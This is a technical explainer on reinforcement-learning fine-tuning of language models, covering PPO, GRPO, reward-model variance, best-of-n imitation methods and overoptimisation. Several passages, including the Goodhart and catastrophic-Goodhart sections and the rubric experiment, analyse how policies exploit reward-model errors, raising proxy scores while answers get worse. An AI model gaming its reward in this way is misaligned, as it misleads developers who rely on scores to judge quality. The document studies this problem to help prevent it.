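If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.10, its gradient raises the probability until it passes 0.12. The objective is then flat, so the token adds nothing more to the update. If the advantage is negative, the gradient lowers the probability until it drops below 0.08. If updates for other tokens lower the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.05, clipping still lets its own gradient raise it again. Clipping has no effect with a single gradient step per batch, because the ratio is always 1.

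The reward model scores only the whole answer, so PPO uses a *value network* to estimate the advantage of particular words. This is an extra copy of the model that predicts the reward still to come from each unfinished answer. Suppose it predicts 1.2 after "The sky turns red because the sun" and 0.4 after "cools down" is added. Ignoring the KL penalty, those two words have a combined advantage of −0.8, even if the rest of the answer is fine. The predictions can be wrong, so most implementations average the change over one token with changes over longer stretches, which include more of the actual result.

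The value network increases the memory and computation that PPO needs. The developer has to hold the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network in memory, and train both the policy and the value network. An inaccurate value network also produces inaccurate advantage estimates. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters throughout, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable, which made it less suitable as the value function.

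### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) drops the value network, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typically the same size as the policy. Instead, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The policy becomes more likely to write the last answer and less likely to write the first two, while the third has no effect. Some code divides by $G - 1$ when computing the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages to −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but it usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

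Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the answer that scored 6 contains one false sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely too, and only comparisons with many other answers can correct this. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that rubrics don't remove the problem, because the program adds up the separate verdicts before it computes the advantage. The update therefore can't target the words that made the answer fail a criterion, even when the grader's verdicts show which criterion it failed.

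Standard GRPO also introduces a distortion by dividing each answer's loss by its length. In an example from the RLHF Book, each token in a four-token answer gets a gradient of 0.25, while each token in a seven-token answer gets 0.14. A long bad answer is therefore penalised less per token than a short bad one.

Developers built many of these methods for exact checks, but a learned scorer can replace those checks. To compare training methods on open-ended tasks, *MatrixReward* (2026) replaced the verifiable reward in GRPO and two of its variants with a judge's score. Other methods in the same comparison rank a group of answers by judging them in pairs. Judging every pair among eight answers in both orders takes 56 judgements, while a knockout tournament takes seven.

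*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It does this by expressing the score as $\tau \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, as in the derivation above.

### What such training achieves

The classic case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained with PPO on 31,000 prompts. In their main models, they also mixed in gradients from the original pretraining task. InstructGPT beat a much larger GPT-3, but this doesn't show how much policy optimisation contributed, because the model had also learned from demonstrations.

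*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, comes closer to isolating it. The experiment used two Pythia models that had learned to summarise Reddit posts from examples. One version of each model then trained with DPO on a fixed set of human preferences. The other version wrote 25 new summaries of each post. A reward model trained on the same preferences ranked these summaries, and the version then trained with the DPO loss on the best and the worst. Both versions took the same number of gradient steps. GPT-4o compared their summaries with human-written ones.

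| Training after pretraining | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters (%) | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Examples, then fixed preference pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Examples, then new samples ranked by the reward model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Examples, then fixed pairs, then ranked samples | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Scoring new samples added about six points in both models without any new human labels. A second pass over the fixed pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. The gain is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information than the preferences it learned from. The paper's favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn to judge from fewer examples, and training against it narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple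 scorer. The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it, and all the win rates come from one automated judge.

Newer training runs often use a judge or a rubric instead of a scalar reward model. Researchers started with broad principles, then wrote criteria for each prompt, and now often update the criteria during training, as *EvoRS* (2026) describes. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model learns both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics, with a separate advantage group for each role.

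*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether better rubrics also make better training rewards. The paper's method produces more detailed criteria that separate good answers from weak ones, and a judge used these criteria to score a policy's answers during training with a variant of GRPO. The new rubrics gave a significantly stronger reward signal than earlier rubric methods. The paper then evaluated the trained policies on two benchmarks, one close to the general assistant prompts used in training and one on difficult health questions. Both benchmarks also use rubrics for grading, so a policy could have scored well by learning to satisfy rubrics without giving better answers.

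It is harder to score well in this way on benchmarks with known answers. Han and colleagues trained for self-correction with a reward that included a judge's score, and this training raised results on such benchmarks.

### Unstable updates

Policy optimisation can go wrong even when the reward model is good, often because of the ratio $\rho$. In a long answer, one token with an extreme ratio can dominate an update, and if many tokens pass the clipping limits, the policy learns from only scattered parts of the answer. Clipping also holds back rare tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its gradient vanishes, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, even if it begins the only line of reasoning that works. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a successor to GRPO, uses a single ratio for the whole answer, which reduces the effect of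 any one token with an extreme ratio.

The training software also introduces errors. Large training systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities because they round numbers and split up the arithmetic differently. Many systems also keep generating while the weights change, so some answers come from an older policy. The RLHF Book recommends truncated importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a cap. The cap introduces a small bias but prevents a few tokens from dominating the update.

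### Loss of diversity

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or splits it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, because the objective doesn't reward variety. Someone who asked for a poem every morning would get the same one each time. Korbak and colleagues also cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and code in which training for reward made the output less fluent or more repetitive.

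Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution of outputs is useful even to a person who wants only the best summary, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that compare several samples, such as voting on the answer to a maths problem, need samples that differ.

The KL penalty changes the training target from a single answer to the tilted policy, which keeps some probability on everything the reference policy could write. Many developers who train reasoning models on exact checks have nevertheless dropped the penalty, so their runs no longer target the tilted policy. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the penalty does not increase true reward at a given divergence from the reference policy.

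### The scale of the scores

Doubling every score has the same effect on the tilted policy as halving $\tau$. In the three-answer example, it would raise the good answer's probability from 0.42 to 0.89. A value of $\tau$ that worked with one reward model can therefore be far too low or too high for another, so developers usually normalise the scores first.

GRPO normalises scores separately for each prompt, so scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 on one prompt produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on another. The policy therefore learns as much from differences that may be noise as from clear ones. The KL penalty isn't divided by the standard deviation, so it is 100 times weaker relative to the scores on the first prompt than on the second.

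*Dr. GRPO*, the variant used in the rubric experiment above, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This removes the distortion, but it also gives less weight to rare successes on hard prompts, where the policy may have the most to learn. If only one of four answers succeeds, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful answer's advantage is 1.73 under GRPO and 0.75 under Dr. GRPO.

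If all the scores in a group are equal, neither version learns anything. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term then produces a gradient. To address this, it collects samples with non-zero advantages in a buffer and updates the policy only when the buffer is full. Ties are common with pass-or-fail checks and short rubrics, and rarer with scalar reward models.

### A reward model that barely separates the answers

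Scores that are nearly equal can also slow training to a crawl, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy is the share of pairs it puts in the right order, and a model can rank every pair correctly with gaps of a thousandth of a point. What drives a policy gradient is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy actually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

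$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy score. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly.

Low variance in the scores also brings the target policy closer to the starting policy. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilted policy raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\tau$, so halving $\sigma$ cuts that gain to a quarter.

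In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues constructed a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one speeds up training because it gives a high score to a single excellent answer and misranks nearly everything else. The proof assumes each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a neural network, so they also tested the idea in experiments.

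In one experiment, researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, treating the scores of a gold reward model as the true reward. Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. For a sixth, the researchers compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before training the policy.

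| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the imperfect models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a model built to be accurate but have low reward variance. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest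 correlation, at 0.94.

The reward model's accuracy still mattered in longer runs. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained against more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward while diverging less from the reference policy.

Variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models against four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate, had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. A developer can check a reward model for low variance and inaccuracy with little work by sampling a few answers per prompt from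 the policy, measuring how far apart their scores are, and having people judge some of the pairs.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation should offset part of the slowdown by enlarging small gaps between rewards, but it enlarges noise just as much. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it only ranks answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, even if the gaps are tiny.

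## Training a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers

Best-of-n sampling costs $n$ generations every time a user asks a question. A developer can pay that cost during training instead, by selecting winners on a set of training prompts and teaching the model to write such answers in a single draw. The simplest version is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*:

1. The model writes $n$ answers to each training prompt.
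2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the winners with the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, as if people had written them as demonstrations.
4. The updated model writes the next set of answers, and the process repeats.

The gains compound over rounds, because picking the best of four answers from a model that already writes best-of-4 answers is the same as picking the best of 16 from the original model. In the three-answer example, perfect imitation of best-of-4 would raise the good answer's share from 5% to 18.5% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. Those three rounds are equivalent to best-of-64 but take 12 draws per prompt instead of 64.

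Several groups used versions of this loop in 2023. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, trained models on best-of-n answers with the supervised loss. Meta did much the same during the iterative fine-tuning of Llama 2 (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024, *BOND*). ReST, or reinforced self-training, is a similar method. A later variant alternates between generating answers and fine-tuning on the best ones, which makes good answers more likely in the next round.

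### Why best-of-n is worth imitating

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the best-of-n distribution, which the model is trained to imitate, has almost the highest win rate against the original model of any distribution with the same KL divergence from it.

Because a policy's win rate against the reference is the average percentile of its answers, the policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence is a tilted policy that uses the percentile $u$ as its score. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where a larger $c$ allows more divergence. Its win rate and divergence are

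$$\text{win rate} = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{c(e^c - 1)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{e^c - 1} - \log\frac{e^c - 1}{c}.$$

With $c = 4.80$, the win rate is 0.80 and the divergence is 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 has the same win rate at 0.636 nats, about 3% more. The two policies reweight answers in similar ways. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of the best answers by 4.8 and that of a median answer by 0.44, while best-of-4 multiplies them by 4 and 0.5. The optimal policy also keeps about 4% of the worst answers' probability, whereas best-of-4 removes nearly all of it.

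| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate (%) | Highest possible win rate at that divergence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.12 | 94.13 |

The gap is largest at $n = 2$, where it is just under one percentage point.

All of this concerns the ranking by the proxy score, not the true reward. If the reward model ranks padded answers above correct ones, best-of-n is a nearly optimal way to get padded answers. The proof also assumes that no two answers tie.

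Best-of-n is also not nearly optimal for the average score. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.74 and an average score of 1.13. The ordinary tilted policy at the same divergence has a lower win rate, 0.71, but a higher average score, 1.32. Win rate counts narrow and large wins equally. Gui and colleagues consider that natural for scores learned from pairwise choices, but less suitable when the size of a score is itself meaningful.

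They also see an advantage in not having to estimate the KL divergence. Policy optimisation estimates it from samples, and an optimiser can exploit errors in that estimate. Best-of-n controls the divergence through $n$ alone. In their experiments, answer length varied widely between trained models, but the estimated divergence didn't reflect this.

### BoNBoN: learning from winners and losers

Supervised training on winners alone learns slowly because it discards $n-1$ of every $n$ answers, although with unlimited data the policy that minimises this loss is exactly the best-of-n policy. Gui and colleagues found that training this way only marginally improved on the reference model. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that this method did not achieve a good trade-off between reward and divergence.

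BoNBoN also uses the lowest-scoring answer in each group. Best-of-n raises the log odds of the winner over the loser by a known average amount,

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

which is 1 for $n = 2$, 5.5 for $n = 4$ and about 18 for $n = 8$. For each pair, the loss is the squared difference between this target and the change the model has actually made. It has the same form as the loss in IPO, a relative of DPO, but $n$ fixes the target, so the developer doesn't have to tune it.

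The pairwise loss depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so a model trained on it alone can reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the supervised loss on winners, weighted so that the two parts contribute about equally.

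They tested BoNBoN on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, with $n$ up to 8. DPO and IPO could match its win rates, but only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of an answer. They did not test PPO. The same off-the-shelf reward model labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment measures how efficiently each method raises a score, not whether people would prefer the answers.

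### BOND: matching the whole distribution

Sessa and colleagues treat the problem as matching two distributions, the policy $\pi$ and its best-of-n version $\pi^{(n)}$. The KL divergence between them depends on which way it is measured, and each direction leads to a different training method.

The *forward* divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi)$, is large when the policy rarely writes answers that best-of-n often returns. Minimising it amounts to supervised training on the answers best-of-n selects, and can spread the policy too widely. The *backward* divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)})$, is large when the policy writes answers that best-of-n would rarely return. Minimising it can make the policy too narrow.

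Minimising the backward divergence is ordinary policy optimisation with a different score. Apart from a correction for repeated answers, best-of-n multiplies reference probabilities by $u^{n-1}$, which equals $\exp((n-1)\log u)$. Best-of-n is therefore the tilted policy for the score $\log u$ with a KL coefficient of $1/(n-1)$, so a larger $n$ means a weaker penalty. This score rewards avoiding bad answers more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises $\log u$ by 3.9, while moving from the median to the 99th percentile raises it by only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this property and the score's dependence on rank alone make it harder to exploit.

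BOND minimises a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences, called the *Jeffreys divergence*. In an experiment training a T5 model to summarise news articles with $n = 8$, equal weights reduced both divergences. The answers' log percentiles rose about as much as with the backward divergence alone, and more than with the forward divergence alone.

A large $n$ remains expensive, because supervised training on winners needs all $n$ draws. BOND gets round this by imitating best-of-2 repeatedly, each time starting from an *anchor*, a recent version of the policy. In the practical algorithm, J-BOND, each training step works as follows:

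1. The policy writes one answer to the prompt, and the anchor writes two.
2. The supervised part of the update raises the probability of the better anchor answer.
3. The policy's own answer gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for moving away from the anchor. The policy-gradient part of the update uses this reward.
4. The anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, 2% in the main experiments.

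The constant $\log 16$ makes the crude reward correct on average for a median answer. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers one time in four, so its average reward is $-\frac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$, which is its log percentile.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm without PPO's clipping or value network. They chose REINFORCE because earlier work had found that it outperformed PPO. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between proxy score and divergence than REINFORCE with any of four KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1. They published these results as curves, without a summary number or a measure of true quality. With J-BOND, the developer doesn't have to choose a KL coefficient in advance for the whole run, but divergence keeps growing as the anchor moves, so the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

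Google used J-BOND to train its open Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 models in 2024. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in much more than this algorithm.

### Variational best-of-n: a direct comparison with PPO

Amini and colleagues use PPO to minimise only the backward divergence. Standard training uses the same algorithm, so comparing their method with PPO on the raw score mainly tests the change of objective. Because $n$ is just a number in the method's formula, raising it from 10 to 100 requires no extra samples.

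The method needs each answer's percentile, which the program estimates by scoring a set of reference answers to every prompt before training. On all 5,000 prompts tested, the distributions estimated from 250 reference answers per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those estimated from 600. Even 32 reference answers per prompt gave competitive results and took only ten minutes on one A100 GPU.

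In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They trained models at many regularisation strengths and picked out those on the *Pareto front*, meaning that no other trained model did better on both reward and divergence.

| Training method | Share of the front by win rate (%) | Share of the front by average score (%) |
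|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50 | 50 |
| DPO | 42 | 10 |
| PPO on the raw score | 4 | 33 |
| BoNBoN | 4 | 7 |

PPO does much better by average score than by win rate, as expected, because it maximises average score. In theory, no policy can beat PPO's target on average score at the same divergence, but variational best-of-n accounted for more of the front of average score against divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of its target. Amini and colleagues ran PPO with a software library's default settings, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than every trained model.

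The second experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model judged the summaries. Variational best-of-n had significantly higher win rates than PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and about equal win rates at 0.75 and 1. The experiment used $n = 100$ and a single KL coefficient for PPO, 0.05, chosen to correspond to that value of $n$.

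Best-of-100 sampling again did better at every temperature, so the imitation was incomplete. In one published example, the judge scored the reference model's summary 3.1, PPO's 4.6, variational best-of-n's 6.8 and best-of-n sampling's 9.2.

### WIND: repeated selection as a game

A developer can repeatedly train a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the end point of this process as a *Nash equilibrium* of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score wins. At the equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

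They proved that repeated best-of-n converges to an equilibrium of a version of this game in which the payoff is the logarithm of the chance of winning. If each round replaces the model with its best-of-n version, the final policy gives only the highest-scoring answers. If each round also mixes in some of the reference policy, the process converges to an equilibrium with a KL penalty.

The logarithm makes the game hard to solve from samples. A single comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of winning, but not of its logarithm, which takes many comparisons to estimate well. WIND (win rate dominance) therefore drops the logarithm. Yang and colleagues showed that the games with and without it have nearly the same solution when the KL coefficient is small. Their algorithm needs only two answers per prompt in each round. It can also learn from a judge that compares answers in pairs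 without scoring them individually.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 prompts per round. They compared their method with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, which is based on a similar game but draws more answers per prompt.

| Method, after three rounds | GSM8K, maths (%) | MMLU, knowledge (%) | HellaSwag, common sense (%) | MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
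| SPPO | 74.9 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.2 | 65.9 | 79.3 | 8.20 |

WIND's MT-Bench score rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.20 after the third, while SPPO's fell from 8.03 to 7.91. WIND also took less time to run. But the differences in accuracy are mostly small, and the comparison includes neither PPO nor the untrained starting model.

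### Training a model that will be sampled n times

The methods above are meant to make best-of-n unnecessary. If a developer plans to keep using it after training, the model that gives the best single answers isn't always the best choice. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 30% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model does better, at 50% against 30%. With 32 attempts and a perfect selector, the first still solves half, but the second solves nearly all of them.

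In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) therefore train the model on the result of the whole procedure. The model writes $n$ answers, a scorer picks one, and the update depends on whether that answer is correct.

When the scorer is an exact check, this favours hard problems. If $p$ is the model's chance of failing on a single attempt, one version of the method weights each correct answer that it selects by

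$$\frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^n}.$$

With $n = 32$, the weight is 0.85 on a problem the model fails 99% of the time, 0.13 on one it fails 90% of the time, and practically zero on one it fails half the time. At least one of 32 attempts will almost certainly solve that last problem, so making the model more reliable on it barely raises the chance of success.

On the MATH benchmark, this kind of training raised the share of problems that Gemma 2B solved at least once in 32 attempts from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. Standard reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

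Another version lets a learned scorer pick the answer but still rewards the model for being correct, so the model can learn to write answers that the scorer judges accurately. This raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, which suggests that the model got better at working with its scorer rather than at finding new solutions. Standard training with the scorer's output as the reward did poorly, probably because the model exploited the scorer's errors.

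*InfAlign* (2025) handles open-ended answers, which have no exact check. It proves that for any way of using the model's samples, there is a transformed score for which ordinary KL-penalised training gives the best policy. The practical method converts each score to a percentile by comparing it with the scores of 100 reference answers to the same prompt, transforms that percentile, and trains the model on the result with PPO.

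For best-of-4, a good transformation is $e^{10u}$. Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile then adds about 80 times as much reward as moving from the 10th to the median. Improving weak answers adds little reward because the selection step will discard them anyway. For safety, the worst answers matter most, because an attacker may resample until the model produces something harmful. The transformation $-e^{-10u}$ therefore concentrates the reward on removing the worst answers.

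The experiments used PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and compared the method with PPO on the raw score, IPO, BoNBoN and BOND. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, judged the answers. When both the trained model and the reference model used best-of-4, the method's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best alternative's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. When an attacker picked the worst of four answers, the method's win rate was up to 5% higher on harmlessness.

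Using the plain percentile as the score also worked well for single answers. It beat IPO, BoNBoN and BOND on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched them on summaries. Its trade-off between win rate and divergence was similar to that of GRPO, which generates its comparison answers during training. Drawing the 100 reference answers once takes less compute, but the comparison becomes less informative as the policy improves. Once most of the policy's answers outscore all 100, those answers receive the same reward, so training no longer favours the better ones. GRPO and J-BOND avoid this by comparing each answer with answers from a current or recent version of the model.

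## Overoptimisation: when a higher score means a worse answer

Sampling, revision and policy optimisation can all keep raising the proxy score after the answers have started to get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer track what people want.

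### Selecting on a noisy score

Write the proxy score as $r = R + e$ again, and suppose that the true reward $R$ and the error $e$ are independent, normally distributed and average zero. Gao and colleagues give the average true reward of the answers with a particular score:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise. If both standard deviations are 1, the proxy score has a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy score by 2.50 and the true reward by 1.25, whereas a perfect reward model would have raised the true reward by 1.77. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy score by 4.58 and the true reward by 2.29. The answers therefore keep improving as n increases, even though the gap between the proxy gain and the true gain widens.

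The same is true of policy optimisation. The tilted policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by $\exp(R/\tau) \cdot \exp(e/\tau)$, up to a constant. Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward. At a given $\tau$, the true reward therefore rises as much as it would with a perfect reward model. The noise only increases the divergence, doubling it if the error and the true reward have equal variances. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, then at a divergence of $K$ nats the true reward rises by $\sigma\sqrt{K}$ with equal variances and by $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ without noise.

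Noise of this kind can explain why a policy's true reward is lower than its score, but not why optimisation makes the policy worse. The true reward can fall only if the errors are sometimes enormous or depend on the quality of the answer.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ as $x$ grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed. If the true reward almost never exceeds 5 and errors are heavy-tailed, an answer that scores 1,000 almost certainly has a huge error and an ordinary true reward.

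A KL penalty might seem to prevent this, because such answers are extremely rare under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it may not. Their argument constructs a policy that gets a high average score at almost no divergence:

1. Choose a high score $t$ and an amount $g$ by which to raise the average.
2. Increase the total probability of the answers that score above $t$ to $g/t$, and scale down all the others to make room.
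3. The answers above $t$ now add at least $(g/t) \times t = g$ to the average score.
4. The divergence is at most about $\frac{g}{t}\log\frac{g/t}{P(r > t)}$, where $P(r > t)$ is the reference policy's chance of scoring above $t$.

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(r > t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence in step 4 shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises, but the gain in step 3 does not. The table shows this for $g = 10$, first with a tail that falls as $1/t^3$ and then with one that falls as $e^{-t}$.

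| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above $t$ | Divergence, tail $1/t^3$ (nats) | Divergence, tail $e^{-t}$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In the last row, a penalty with $\tau = 1$ takes 0.0003 off the objective when the tail is heavy, while the average score rises by at least 10. The policy gives an ordinary reference answer 99,999 times in 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so the optimisation achieves almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the true reward only returns to its starting level.

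Programs that sample until an answer reaches a target score have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues showed that as the target rises, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to the reference average if the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed. The average true reward instead rises without limit if the errors have light enough tails and the true reward has no upper limit.

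A real training run might never reach the policy in the proof. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it is only one of many policies with a high objective, and that the training dynamics determine which one a run reaches. The algorithm would also have to sample an extreme answer before reinforcing it. With the $1/t^3$ tail, an answer scoring above a million turns up once in $10^{18}$ draws.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's scores for the random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings had heavy tails. They then used an optimiser to search for token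 strings with extreme scores. The best string it found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

These tests cover only two models and a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, if errors in today's reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the declines other researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the errors depend on the quality of the answer.

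### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

One of their examples shows how such dependence does harm. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers correctly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average. On the mediocre answers in between, its errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. An answer with a true reward of 6 or more comes up about once in a billion draws, while a mediocre answer that scores 6 or more comes up about once in 800. Picking the very highest scores therefore picks mediocre answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

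Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which errors do the most damage. They treat the reward model as a function $f$ that turns the true reward into the proxy score. Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference policy's answers, so the reward model may put answers in the wrong order but uses the same range of scores as a perfect one. The true reward is then the answer's percentile, and its average is the win rate against the reference policy. For the tilted policy, the win rate is

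$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\tau}\, du}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau} - 1)},$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of an answer with proxy score $u$. The exponential gives the top of the ranking most of the weight. With $\tau$ at 0.2, an answer with a proxy score of 1 counts 148 times as much as one with a score of 0.

The table applies the formula to a perfect reward model and to three that put part of the ranking in exactly reverse order.

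| KL divergence (nats) | No errors (%) | Bottom half reversed (%) | Top tenth reversed (%) | Top half reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 59.7 |
| 0.65 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 63.2 |
| 2.00 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 |
| 3.61 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 51.0 |

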